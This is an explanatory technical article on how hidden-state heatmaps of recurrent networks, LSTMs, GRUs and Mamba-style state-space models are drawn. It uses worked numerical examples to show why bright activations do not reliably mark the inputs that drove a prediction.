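# Hidden-state heatmaps of recurrent networks and what they show about the inputs behind a prediction

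## What a hidden-state heatmap is and how one is drawn

A recurrent neural network, or recurrent network, reads a sequence one step at a time. The sequence might be the words of a film review, the letters of a stretch of DNA or the samples of a heart recording. After each step, the network has a vector of numbers, called its hidden state, which it passes to the next step. In a classifier, a final layer turns the hidden states into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

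A hidden-state heatmap is a plot of a recurrent network's hidden-state vectors, with sequence position along one axis and colour showing value. Some heatmaps show a single sequence, while class-average heatmaps show the average over all sequences of one class. Researchers draw them because a class score alone doesn't show which part of the sequence mattered. Hidden states are readily available because the network already computes one per position, and they line up with the input without further work.

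### How a recurrent network classifies a sequence

Take a network whose task is to decide whether a short DNA fragment contains the letter T. Nobody needs a neural network for this, but the task is small enough to follow by hand. The fragment is ACTGGC. The network receives each letter as a vector x_t of four numbers, with a 1 in that letter's place and 0 elsewhere. At each position t it computes a new hidden state from the letter and the previous state:

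h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b)

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) write the simple recurrent network this way in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*. The matrix W multiplies the input, the matrix U multiplies the previous state, and b is a constant offset. Training sets all three, and the network uses the same values at every position. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Each coordinate of h_t is called a unit, and its value at a given step is its activation.

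In this example, the network has two units with weights chosen by hand. Unit 1 receives +2 from a T and nothing from the other letters. Unit 2 receives +1 from a G and −1 from a C. At each step, unit 1 also receives its full previous value, and unit 2 receives half of its own. Both units start at zero, and b is zero. When the network reaches the T, unit 1's activation rises to tanh(2) = 0.96. The next letter, a G, adds nothing to unit 1, so the activation falls to tanh(0.964) = 0.75, then to 0.63, and ends at 0.56. This final value is the network's memory of the T, and it would be zero if the fragment had no T.

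Memory of this kind fades. *Deep learning architectures for prediction of nucleosome positioning from sequences data*, a genetics paper, gives the fading as a reason to use a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in place of the simple network. An LSTM keeps a second, internal vector, the cell state c_t, and controls it with gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector unit by unit (written ⊙), so that 0 blocks a value and 1 lets it through. With σ for the function that squeezes numbers into that range, the parts are:

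- The forget gate, f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t−1) + b_f), sets how much of each old cell value survives.
- The input gate, i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t−1) + b_i), sets how much new material enters the cell.
- The candidate, g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_(t−1) + b_g), is that new material.
- The output gate, o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t−1) + b_o), sets how much of the cell shows in the hidden state.

The network then computes

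c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) stresses that the cell state c_t changes by addition, which lets it hold a value for a long time. In the DNA example, an LSTM could keep its forget gate close to 1 after the T and so preserve the evidence to the end. If it also kept its output gate near 0 until the last letter, the hidden state h_t would stay near 0 until then, so plots of h_t and c_t from the same network can look quite different.

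The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has no separate cell. Its reset gate r_t sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate for the new one, and its update gate z_t mixes old state and candidate:

r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_(t−1) + b_r)

z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_(t−1) + b_z)

h̃_t = tanh(W x_t + U(r_t ⊙ h_(t−1)) + b)

h_t = z_t ⊙ h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t) ⊙ h̃_t

In this form, from Hupkes and colleagues, a z_t near 1 means the unit keeps its old value. Karpathy and colleagues define z_t the other way round, so a value near 1 means the unit replaces it. The two definitions give equivalent networks, but anyone who plots gate values has to check which one the software uses.

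Many classifiers are bidirectional. One recurrent network reads the sequence from left to right, a second reads it from right to left, and the state at each position joins their hidden states, so it depends on the whole sequence. Recurrent networks can also be stacked, with the hidden states of one layer used as the inputs to the next.

### From hidden states to a class

The readout turns hidden states into class scores. Four kinds are common, and what a network's heatmap can mean depends a good deal on which kind it has.

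The oldest and simplest readout uses only the last state, h_T, because it can carry information from everything before it. The class scores are V h_T, where T is the last position and V is a matrix of learned weights. If the DNA network's readout gives unit 1 a weight of 1 and ignores unit 2, its score for "contains a T" is 0.56. A bidirectional network instead joins the final states from both directions.

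A second readout averages the states over all positions and applies V to the average, which gives 0.48 for the fragment. The documentation of *OpenReservoirComputing* (2026), a software library for recurrent networks whose internal weights stay fixed, recommends averaging when the evidence is spread through the sequence, as when the frequency content of a whole signal determines the class. It also drops the first few states, because the network needs some steps to settle. Max-pooling, a similar method, takes each unit's highest activation across all positions.

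Attention replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, give the usual form, in which a learned vector q sets the weights:

α_t = exp(h_t · q) / Σ_j exp(h_j · q)

The readout then uses the sum of α_t h_t over all positions, where the weights α_t are positive and add up to 1. If q is 1 for unit 1 and 0 for every other unit, the T in the fragment gets a weight of 0.25, the two letters before it get 0.10 each, and the score rises to 0.61. Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Exploring Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Forest Classification*, added several such weightings in parallel on top of LSTM and GRU networks that identify tree species from a year of satellite images, hoping each would pick out a different part of the growing season.

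The last kind joins all the states into one long vector and gives every unit at every position its own weight. For the fragment, the vector has twelve numbers (six positions times two units). In *NeuroView-RNN*, Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues (2022) built classifiers this way, after setting negative activations to zero, so that the weights would show how much each time step counts towards each class. This design makes the readout much larger and requires a fixed sequence length, so shorter sequences are padded with zeros.

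### Making the heatmap

The first step is to run the trained network over a sequence and store the hidden state at every position. This gives a matrix with T rows, one per position, and d columns, one per unit. MathWorks' MATLAB tutorial *Visualize Activations of LSTM Network* does this for a network with 100 units and plots the first ten. Its loop passes the network the first time step on every iteration instead of the current one, so anyone who copies the code plots the response to a constant input. The error is easy to miss because the activations still change from step to step.

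With an LSTM, the researcher also has to choose whether to plot the hidden state or the cell state. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) found cell states easier to work with in *LSTMVis*, a tool for exploring recurrent networks. Captions do not always make clear which state a figure shows.

The next choice is which number to plot. Raw activations can be positive or negative. In an LSTM the output gate is never negative, so a negative activation means a negative cell value, as *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction coupling recurrent neural networks* (2026) explains for a network that predicts stress in a metal plate. Whether a negative value raises or lowers a class's score depends on the readout weight that multiplies it. Researchers who care only about the amount of activity take absolute values. *Recurrent neural networks as neuro-computational models of human speech recognition*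 sums the absolute values of all units in a layer at each moment, and adds a second measure that counts only increases, on the idea that a unit moving away from zero signals new information. The norm, the square root of the summed squares, also gives one number per position.

These choices change the picture even for the six-letter fragment:

| Position | Letter | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Signed average | Average of absolute values | Norm | Summed increases in absolute value |
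|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | C | 0.00 | −0.76 | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 3 | T | 0.96 | −0.36 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| 4 | G | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 0.31 |
| 5 | G | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 0.20 |
| 6 | C | 0.56 | −0.51 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

At the final C, the signed average is almost zero because the two units cancel each other out, although their absolute values are large. The brightest position is the second G in three of the four summaries and the T in the fourth.

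Showing each unit separately avoids the cancelling but makes the picture large. The metal-plate heatmap has 64 rows. *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks*, a neuroscience paper, shows all 1,000 units of a network for two types of trial side by side, and rescales each unit to its own mean and spread over time. The rescaling makes quiet units visible but removes any information about which units were quiet. The order of the rows is also arbitrary. Strobelt and colleagues object to heatmaps partly because readers notice bands of neighbouring units, even though the order of the units makes no difference to how the network works.

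Averaging many sequences into one heatmap requires positions that correspond across the sequences. In the metal-plate data they already do, because every loading path changes direction at steps 25, 50 and 75, so an average over 3,000 test cases still has sharp edges there. In genetics, positions can be counted from a landmark. Abbasi-Vineh, Ingvarsson and Farrokhi (2025), in *Deep learning-based investigation of chloroplast translation regulatory sequences*, take the 300 letters before the start of a gene's protein-coding part and count backwards from that point. Without a landmark, one can stretch or shrink every sequence to a common length. Maini and colleagues interpolated each film review onto a scale from 1 to 100 before averaging, so position 50 is halfway through every review, regardless of the words there. They were plotting gradients, but the same procedure works for activations.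 The satellite series of Kirsch and Preisach contain about 24 usable images a year, taken at irregular dates. The tenth image may be from May for one forest and from June for another, so an average would have to match images by date rather than by count.

Then the researcher sorts the sequences by class and averages within each. If H_i[t, k] is the activation of unit k at position t in sequence i, the class-average heatmap for class c is

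M_c[t, k] = (1/N_c) Σ H_i[t, k]

where the sum runs over the N_c sequences in the class. "In the class" can mean the true label or the network's prediction. The two groupings nearly coincide for an accurate classifier, but not quite: the chloroplast model of Abbasi-Vineh and colleagues assigned 5.13% of plant sequences to the algae. Sorting by true label would leave those sequences in the plant average, and sorting by prediction would move them to the algal one. For the question of what drives the prediction, the predicted class is the more natural choice. Taking absolute values before the average or after it gives different maps too, since positive and negative activations cancel across sequences just as they do across units.

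Two class averages often look alike because much of what a network does at each position is unrelated to the class. Subtracting one from the other, D[t, k] = M_A[t, k] − M_B[t, k], removes the common part. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the same idea to two individual sentences of opposite sentiment. They plotted the LSTM states of one sentence above those of the other and added rows showing the absolute difference at each step.

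The last step is to assign colours to the values, and papers differ on which colour means positive. Karpathy and colleagues print −1 in red and +1 in blue, and *Investigating the temporal dynamics of electroencephalogram (EEG) microstates using recurrent neural networks* does the same. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) shows a heatmap with the colours reversed, as does *CNNs, LSTMs, and Attention Networks for Pathology Detection in Medical Data* (2019). A reader who assumes that every paper uses the same colours will get some of the signs backwards. For signed values, the scale should have a neutral colour at zero and extend equally far in both directions, and maps meant to be compared should have the same range. If the software fits the range to each panel separately, a difference of 0.01 in one panel can look as large as a difference of 0.5 in the next.

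### Where the practice came from

*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* traces plots of hidden units to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 trained a recurrent network on an artificial language and examined how its units tracked grammatical relations such as agreement. The current practice dates from June 2015, when two papers appeared within weeks of each other. Karpathy and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code, then coloured the text by the cell value of one unit at a time. Some units tracked quotation marks or line length. Li and colleagues worked with sentiment classifiers and drew the now-familiar grid, with time steps across and units down. In 2016 Strobelt and colleagues described the heatmap along the time axis as the common way to show hidden states.

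Geneticists adopted the method almost immediately. Lee, Park and colleagues (2016), in *deepTarget*, inspected activations along pairs of RNA molecules. Park, Min and colleagues (2016), in *deepMiRGene*, cited both of the 2015 papers and plotted LSTM cell states for one genuine and one false precursor of a microRNA (a short RNA that regulates genes). Medical researchers later applied the method to heart recordings and brain waves. Language researchers had mostly wanted to know what a unit responds to, whereas researchers in genetics and medicine wanted to know which part of a molecule or recording matters. Answering the second question requires comparing classes, and Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf (2021), in *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states*, built software with heatmap matrices to do this.

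The plots are still used in 2026 in computational neuroscience and engineering, as the examples above show, but they are no longer the automatic choice. Kirsch and Preisach explain their forest networks with integrated gradients, which use the derivative of the class score with respect to the input. Abbasi-Vineh and colleagues plot class averages of attention weights and gradients rather than of the raw states.

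### The inference from bright to important

In their review *Sequential Interpretability*, Shickel and Rashidi (2020) separate methods that describe what happens inside a network, such as inspecting activations, from methods that show which time steps a prediction depends on, such as attention and gradients. A hidden-state heatmap plots activations, so it belongs in the first group, but people often read it as if it showed which time steps mattered to the prediction. For example, *Comparative analysis of deep learning and tree-based models in power demand prediction* states beneath heatmaps of 24-hour input sequences that "Bright areas indicate a strong influence on the model's output". The MathWorks tutorial makes the more cautious claim that the map shows how strongly each unit activates and how that changes over time.

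Getting from the modest claim to the strong one takes several assumptions, which papers seldom spell out:

1. The hidden state at a position mainly reflects the input at or near that position, and not something the network read long before.
2. The readout makes use of the state at that position, either directly or through the states that follow.
3. The units that look bright are units to which the readout gives weight, and a larger activation moves the class score further.
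4. An activation near zero means that the position contributes nothing.
5. Whatever summary the researcher takes over units keeps the part of the state that the readout uses.
6. Sequences of the same class carry their evidence at the same aligned positions, so that the class average resembles its members.
7. Where two class averages differ, the cause is evidence that the network uses, and not some other difference between the classes, such as length, padding or overall composition.
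8. The difference is larger than a fresh sample of sequences, or a second training run of the same network, would produce by chance.

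## Theory: what a hidden state says about the input at its position

A bright position marks an important input only if the hidden state there comes mostly from that input. A network with one unit and no tanh shows how badly this can fail. Its update rule is

h_t = 0.9 h_(t−1) + x_t

At each step the unit keeps nine tenths of its old value and adds the new input. With the inputs 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and a starting value of zero, the states are 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. A heatmap of this unit shows nonzero values at four positions, although all four come from the second input.

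### When the size of a state measures the contribution of its input

Substituting the update rule into itself turns each state into a sum over inputs:

h_t = x_t + 0.9 x_(t−1) + 0.81 x_(t−2) + …

The first term comes from the current input, and the rest is carried over from the previous state. If the previous state is zero, h_t is the same size as x_t. If equal inputs keep arriving, the state settles at ten times the size of one input, with nine tenths of it carried over.

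What an input contributes to the prediction depends on the readout as well. Write a for the fraction that the unit keeps, and let the class score be a weighted sum of the states, S = Σ v_t h_t. Replacing each state with its sum over inputs, and collecting the terms that contain x_j, gives

S = Σ_j G_j x_j, where G_j = v_j + a v_(j+1) + a² v_(j+2) + …

The contribution of input j is G_j x_j, which includes its effect on the state at position j and on every later state. G_j is also the derivative of the score with respect to x_j, which gradient methods use. The share of state j is v_j h_j. Contributions and shares both add up to S but divide it differently. They agree on every sequence only if a is zero, which means that the network has no memory, or if the readout uses only the first state. For the size of h_t alone to measure contributions, a must be zero and v_t must be the same at every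 position, which is unlikely in a trained recurrent network.

For the example sequence, two common readouts give these numbers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| State | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | |
| Last-state readout: share of each state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Last-state readout: contribution of each input | 0 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
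| Average readout: share of each state | 0 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.162 | 0.146 | 0.688 |
| Average readout: contribution of each input | 0 | 0.688 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.688 |

The height of the peak doesn't help much either, because the state peaks at 1 wherever the 1 occurs. Moving the 1 from the first position to the last raises its contribution from 0.656 to 1 with the last-state readout, but lowers it from 0.819 to 0.2 with the average, because an early input is present in more of the states.

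In this linear network, subtracting the carry-over recovers the input exactly: h_t − 0.9 h_(t−1) = x_t. With a tanh, the contributions no longer sum to the activation. In the DNA network described earlier, unit 1 rises to 0.964 when it receives a T. If a second T follows, the unit rises to tanh(2 + 0.964) = 0.995. Without the first T the value would be 0.964, and without the second it would be 0.746. Removing them one at a time therefore lowers the activation by 0.03 and 0.25, a total of 0.28, far short of 0.995. There is no single correct way to divide the rest between the two letters. More generally, Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) point out in *Input Switched Affine Networks* that in a nonlinear recurrent network, the contribution of a stretch of text depends on the hidden state at its start.

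Carry-over can make a heatmap vary even when the input never changes. A looping error in the MathWorks tutorial code demonstrates this. The columns of X are time steps and its 12 rows are features, but the loop uses X(:,1), the first time step, on every iteration. The LSTM's state still changes even though its input is always the same 12 numbers.

The one-unit network does the same. Under a constant input of 1, its states are 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 and 4.10, on the way to 10. On a heatmap, this ramp looks like evidence building up, or like a recording whose later part matters more. An LSTM with a hundred units can produce a more complex pattern, because its units settle in different directions and at different speeds. The activations in the tutorial's heatmap change over time, but none of the change reflects a difference in input between time steps. Feeding a trained network a constant sequence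 is therefore an easy way to check any heatmap, because a pattern that also appears under constant input is not evidence about the content of any position.

### Class activation maps: exact for states

Multiplying each state by its readout weights, as in the table above, gives a better map than the raw activations. For readouts that average the states, the result is known as a class activation map. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced it for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The derivation takes two lines. Write h_t[k] for the activation of unit k at position t and V_ck for the weight of unit k in the score of class c. With an average readout over T positions, the score is

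S_c = Σ_k V_ck (1/T) Σ_t h_t[k]

Swapping the two sums gives

S_c = Σ_t M_c(t), where M_c(t) = (1/T) Σ_k V_ck h_t[k]

M_c(t) is the class activation map. Its values add up to the class score, apart from any constant offset in the readout, so each value is the exact contribution of one state to that score. A unit with zero weight adds nothing to the map, and a unit that lowers the class score adds a negative term. Since the predicted class depends only on the differences between scores, M_A(t) − M_B(t) shows which states raised the score of class A relative to class B.

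None of this shows how much each input contributed to the score. In the DNA network with an average readout, the score of 0.48 is the sum of 0.16 at the T and 0.12, 0.11 and 0.09 at the G, G and C that follow. Those last three positions account for two thirds of the score, although their letters added nothing to it.

Zhou and colleagues link states to inputs by assuming that each unit responds to a pattern within its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this step "a huge leap of trust", but defends it for convolutional networks because they preserve local information. Zhou and colleagues' results support that defence. They used their maps to draw boxes around objects, with a network trained without boxes. Allowed five guesses per image, the network failed on 37.1% of test images, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet,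 an older network trained with boxes.

The same reasoning works for convolutional networks that classify time series. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Classify Sitting and Sleep History*, Tuckwell, Keal and colleagues (2022) drew class activation maps over movement recordings from sensors on drivers' thighs. The filter sizes of the smaller of their two networks imply that each position in its last convolutional layer depends on 154 samples, or about 8 seconds, of a window of 4,096 samples, or over three minutes. A bright spot on such a map can therefore be off by a few seconds at most. In a recurrent network that reads forwards, the receptive field of h_t is everything from the start of the sequence to position t, and the formula for the map doesn't show how quickly a trained network loses information about earlier inputs.

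The formula also has to match the readout. For a last-state readout, the exact map puts the whole score on the final position, which is correct but uninformative. For an attention readout, the share of state t is α_t Σ_k V_ck h_t[k], but the weight α_t depends on all the states. A map that uses one weight per unit at every position, when the readout doesn't, can highlight positions that have no effect on the output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained an image classifier with some readout weights fixed at zero, so that the bottom 24% of the image could not influence the output. They then applied GradCAM, a popular extension of class activation maps that gives each unit a single weight, its average gradient over the whole image. GradCAM still highlighted parts of the bottom 24%.

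They also prove that for a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters and half of its readout masked, the expected GradCAM score is positive wherever the image has any activity, including the masked half. A recurrent classifier that reads only its last state has the same structure, because its readout gives zero weight to every earlier state. Multiplying an earlier state by V gives the scores the network would have produced if the sequence had stopped there. Those scores may be worth knowing, but they don't divide the final score among the positions.

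### NeuroView-RNN: a separate weight for every step

In NeuroView-RNN, the design by Barberan and colleagues with separate readout weights for every position, the score for class c is

S_c = Σ_t v_(c,t) · ReLU(h_t)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and v_(c,t) is a vector with one weight per unit. Each term is the exact share of one rectified state, so the design does for a position-specific readout what the class activation map does for an average.

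NeuroView-RNN is often more accurate than ordinary recurrent networks, and where it is less accurate the loss is small. On 20 time-series data sets, Barberan and colleagues compared simple, GRU and LSTM versions of NeuroView-RNN with ordinary versions that used either a last-state or an average readout. The best NeuroView model beat the best ordinary one on 14 data sets, tied on 3 and lost narrowly on 3. Some gains in accuracy were large, such as from 49.6% to 74.7% on Adiac and from 79.6% to 100% on Wine. The researchers report the best of three hidden-state sizes for every model, which somewhat inflates all the accuracies. On film reviews, where shorter texts need padding, NeuroView-RNN was about two percentage points less accurate. In video action recognition it reached 78.3%, against 72.4% for the best ordinary model.

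The plots are harder to trust than the accuracies because they show the average readout weight at each step without the activation that multiplies it. These weights are the same for every sequence, so the plots cannot show why a particular sequence got its label. Showing that would require plotting the products v_(c,t) · ReLU(h_t).

In the two-class data set Chinatown, which has 24 time steps, the positive weights for one class are the negative weights for the other, as expected when only the difference between the scores matters. Barberan and colleagues nevertheless list steps 4 to 7 as the most important for class 0 and steps 0 to 3 as the most important for class 1. Both groups of steps matter to both classes, since a state that counts in favour of one class counts equally against the other.

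The pattern of weights also varies between networks trained for the same task. On one data set, changing only the random starting values of the recurrent weights moved the largest weights to other time steps. On another, the simple, GRU and LSTM networks had similar weights at the last few steps but different weights in the middle. For film reviews, Barberan and colleagues looked up the words at the ten most heavily weighted positions in the top five reviews of each class. They found "bad" and "pointless" for negative reviews and "perfect" for positive ones, along with pronouns and prepositions. This only weakly supports reading the weights as word importance, because each weight belongs to a fixed position, whatever word is there, and the state at that position also reflects all the words before it.

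Even the exact shares can mislead about inputs. Suppose a readout of this kind gives the state at position 2 a weight of −0.9, the state at position 3 a weight of 1, and all others zero. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, the one-unit network has states of 1 and 0.9 there. The two states have large shares, −0.9 and +0.9, but the score is zero. The input at position 2 contributed nothing because this readout subtracts the carry-over from position 2 and responds only to the input at position 3.

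### Bright units that don't count and dark ones that do

A plain heatmap does not include the readout weights. In the DNA network, unit 2 responds to G and C, but its readout weight is zero. The second G was the brightest position in the fragment by three of the four summaries tabulated earlier, but it contributes nothing to the score for "contains a T".

A unit with zero readout weight can still affect the prediction. In most recurrent networks the matrix U passes each unit's activation to other units at the next step, and some of those may have large readout weights. Unit 2 is irrelevant because it has zero readout weight and no connection to unit 1. With a last-state readout, a unit's relevance depends on its readout weight at the final step and, at earlier steps, on its influence on the final activations of units with nonzero readout weights.

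The network of Foerster and colleagues predicts the next character of a text from an alphabet of 27, using a hidden state of 216 units. Its readout has 27 outputs, so it responds to at most 27 independent directions in the state space. The remaining 189 directions feed into later states but don't affect the current prediction. For each character, the network adds a fixed vector to its state, and the vector's length correlates strongly with how common the character is. When Foerster and colleagues separated the two sets of directions, they found the correlation in the 189 that the readout doesn't use and little of it in the other 27. A heatmap of the state's norm would therefore partly display character frequency.

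Low activations cause the opposite error. If the readout gives a unit a weight of −2 for class A and the unit is normally at 0.8, a drop to 0.1 raises the score for A by 1.4, and this evidence appears as a dark patch on the heatmap. An input can also matter where the state is zero. With the input 0, 1, −0.9, 0, 0, the one-unit network has the states 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The heatmap seems to locate the evidence exactly, with one bright position and nothing after it. With the last-state readout, however, input 2 contributes +0.729, and input 3, at the first dark position after the peak, contributes −0.729 and cancels it.

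### Output gates and second directions

The LSTM from the earlier DNA example stores the T in its cell state behind a nearly closed output gate. If the cell value is 1 from the T onwards, and the gate is 0.05 until the final C, where it rises to 0.9, the hidden state is 0.05 × tanh(1) = 0.04 at the T and at both Gs, and 0.9 × tanh(1) = 0.69 at the C. A hidden-state heatmap therefore has its highest value at the C, while a cell-state heatmap shows a plateau that correctly starts at the T and continues to the end. The output gate is working as intended. *Understanding LSTM* (2019) explains that output gates learn to control access to a cell's contents, which protects other cells from disturbance.

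Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, unroll the cell state in the same way as the one-unit example:

c_t = Σ_j (i_j ⊙ f_(j+1) ⊙ … ⊙ f_t) ⊙ g_j

Each past candidate g_j enters the cell state weighted by the product of its input gate and all the forget gates since. This suggests plotting i_j ⊙ g_j, which is what the network adds to the cell at step j. In the example, that plot is bright only at the T. It still doesn't measure the input alone, because the input gate and the candidate also depend on the previous hidden state.

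Levy and colleagues tested how much the second dependence matters by replacing the candidate with a linear function of the current input alone. On the Penn Treebank, a standard language-modelling dataset, this changed a medium-sized network's perplexity (lower is better) from 83.9 to 80.5. Removing the gates and keeping the ordinary candidate raised it to 140.9. In English-to-German translation, the quality score fell from 38.2 to 37.8 with the simpler candidate and to 26.5 without gates. So an LSTM can do well on these language tasks when each candidate reflects only its own input and the gates handle the context. An ordinary LSTM can still mix context into its candidates, and the experiment doesn't measure how much it does.

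In a bidirectional network, the hidden state at a position also depends on later inputs. If a second unit runs through the example sequence from right to left under the same rule, its states, listed from left to right, are 0.9, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The norm of the two units together is 0.9, 1.41, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so it is nonzero at all five positions, including the one before the input that matters. The norm correctly peaks at position 2, but the usual readout takes the forward state at the last position and the backward state at the first, so it uses neither state from position 2.

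Heatmaps are easier to read when the two directions are plotted separately, because each direction responds to an input only at that input's position and at the positions it reads afterwards. Judging such plots by eye still has limits. Barberan and colleagues plot readout weights for the two directions of one network, and they write in the text that the directions emphasise different steps but in the caption that the two are very similar.

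### The same network with a different heatmap

All of this takes the units as given, but in a purely linear recurrent network even the choice of units is arbitrary. For any invertible matrix R, replacing h_t with R h_t, the recurrent matrix U with R U R⁻¹, the input matrix W with R W, and the readout V with V R⁻¹ leaves every class score unchanged for every input. If R is a rotation by 45 degrees, a state of (1, 0), with one bright unit and one dark, becomes (0.71, 0.71). A rotation preserves the norm of the state, but a general R changes that too.

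Foerster and colleagues used this freedom to interpret a network that has no tanh or other nonlinearity. The current character selects which matrix multiplies the state. They trained a version with 35 units to count the nesting depth of two kinds of brackets. A heatmap of the individual units is hard to interpret, but after a change of basis, each state has exactly four active coordinates, two for the current depths and two for the depths one step earlier. Eleven of the 35 dimensions had no noticeable effect on the computation.

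Nonlinearities restrict this freedom, because a function such as tanh acts on each unit separately. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which linear transformations of the units each nonlinearity allows. With no nonlinearity, any invertible matrix is allowed. A sigmoid allows only reordering the units, and ReLU also allows multiplying each by a positive number. They checked the result on a small image classifier by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. Random rotations reduced accuracy much more than allowed transformations did. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) likewise reports that retraining could not undo a random rotation.

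There is some reason to look at single units in networks with nonlinearities. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such a set of units a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages meaningful features to line up with single units, but notes that they often don't.

Networks that compute the same function can still produce different heatmaps. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit in a simple recurrent network leaves the output unchanged but swaps red and blue in that unit's row. Splitting a unit into two identical copies and halving their outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. Doing this to unit 1 of the DNA network moves the maximum of the norm from the second G to the T, where the norm is now 1.41. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that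 networks computing the same function can have "drastically different hidden activations", and that spare units increase the number of possibilities. A summary that treats all units alike therefore depends partly on which of these equivalent networks training happened to produce. The class activation map avoids this problem because it multiplies the units by their readout weights, and any change to the units that preserves the readout's function, such as copying or sign reversal, also adjusts those weights.

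### State-space models: an exact split by input

In a state-space model the update is linear in the previous state, so the derivation for the one-unit network carries over. For one channel of the input, a layer computes

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

where y_t is the output that the layer passes on. Starting from a state of zero, the first three states are

h_1 = B_1 x_1

h_2 = A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2

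h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3

and in general

h_t = Σ_(j=1..t) (Π_(k=j+1..t) A_k) B_j x_j

Setting A to 0.9 and B to 1 gives the first example. Each term contains the value of one input, so the state of a single layer is exactly a sum of contributions from each input position.

The network of Foerster and colleagues allows the same kind of split, which extends to the prediction. After the text "annual reve", the letters "reve" alone favour an r, as in "reverse". Adding the contribution from "annual" makes n more likely, as in "revenue". The network matched an LSTM of the same size on Wikipedia text, with 1.58 bits per character against 1.59, but did clearly worse on a larger and more varied collection (1.36 against 1.1).

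Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, applied the unrolled formula to Mamba, a state-space model that computes A_t, B_t and C_t from the input at each step. Multiplying the state by C_t gives the output as a weighted sum of inputs, with the weights

α_(t,j) = C_t (Π_(k=j+1..t) A_k) B_j

Ali and colleagues call these weights hidden attention because, like a transformer's attention weights, they measure how much position j contributes to position t. A plot of them has outputs along one axis and inputs along the other, so it shows separately the contributions that a hidden-state heatmap adds together.

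An input's contribution is its weight times its value, α_(t,j) x_j, so the weight alone does not measure it. *Sequential Token Merging* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden-state heatmaps with attention maps for Mamba models that classify images. The hidden-state heatmaps resembled the content of the image much more closely, while the attention maps were brightest around the position that collects the class evidence, whatever the image. Wen and colleagues note that the formula for the state includes the input values and the formula for the weights does not. The resemblance therefore shows that the states contain image content, but it does not show which patches decided the class.

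In Mamba, the formula's shares add up to the state for a given sequence, but they don't predict what happens when an input changes. A_k depends on the input at step k, so an input can change the prediction by erasing what came earlier. Suppose one channel has the values 1, 0, 0, with B fixed at 1, and the other channels of the third input set A_3 to 0.1 instead of the usual 0.9. The final state is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09, and the formula assigns all of it to the first input. Replacing the third input with one that leaves A_3 at 0.9 would raise the state to 0.81, so the third input has an effect of −0.72 even though its share is zero.

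### Gates, convolutions and stacked layers

In a full Mamba block, a short convolution before the recurrence mixes each position with its neighbours, and then SiLU, a function that multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, acts on the result. After the recurrence, a gate computed from the input multiplies the output. The output can still be split into contributions from the same terms, because the gate multiplies every term at position t by the same number, although that number also depends on the input.

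SiLU is harder to handle, because the SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs. If two neighbouring inputs each contribute 1 to the convolution, the result is SiLU(2) = 1.76, whereas SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) = 1.46. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, handle this by treating the sigmoid in SiLU as a fixed multiplier, here 0.88. Each input then receives 1 × 0.88, and the two shares add up to 1.76. This lets them combine the convolution, SiLU, recurrence and gate into one matrix per channel, and they do much the same for two related architectures, Griffin and RWKV. The totals are right, but the multiplier depends on both inputs, so this is one convention among several for dividing the output between them.

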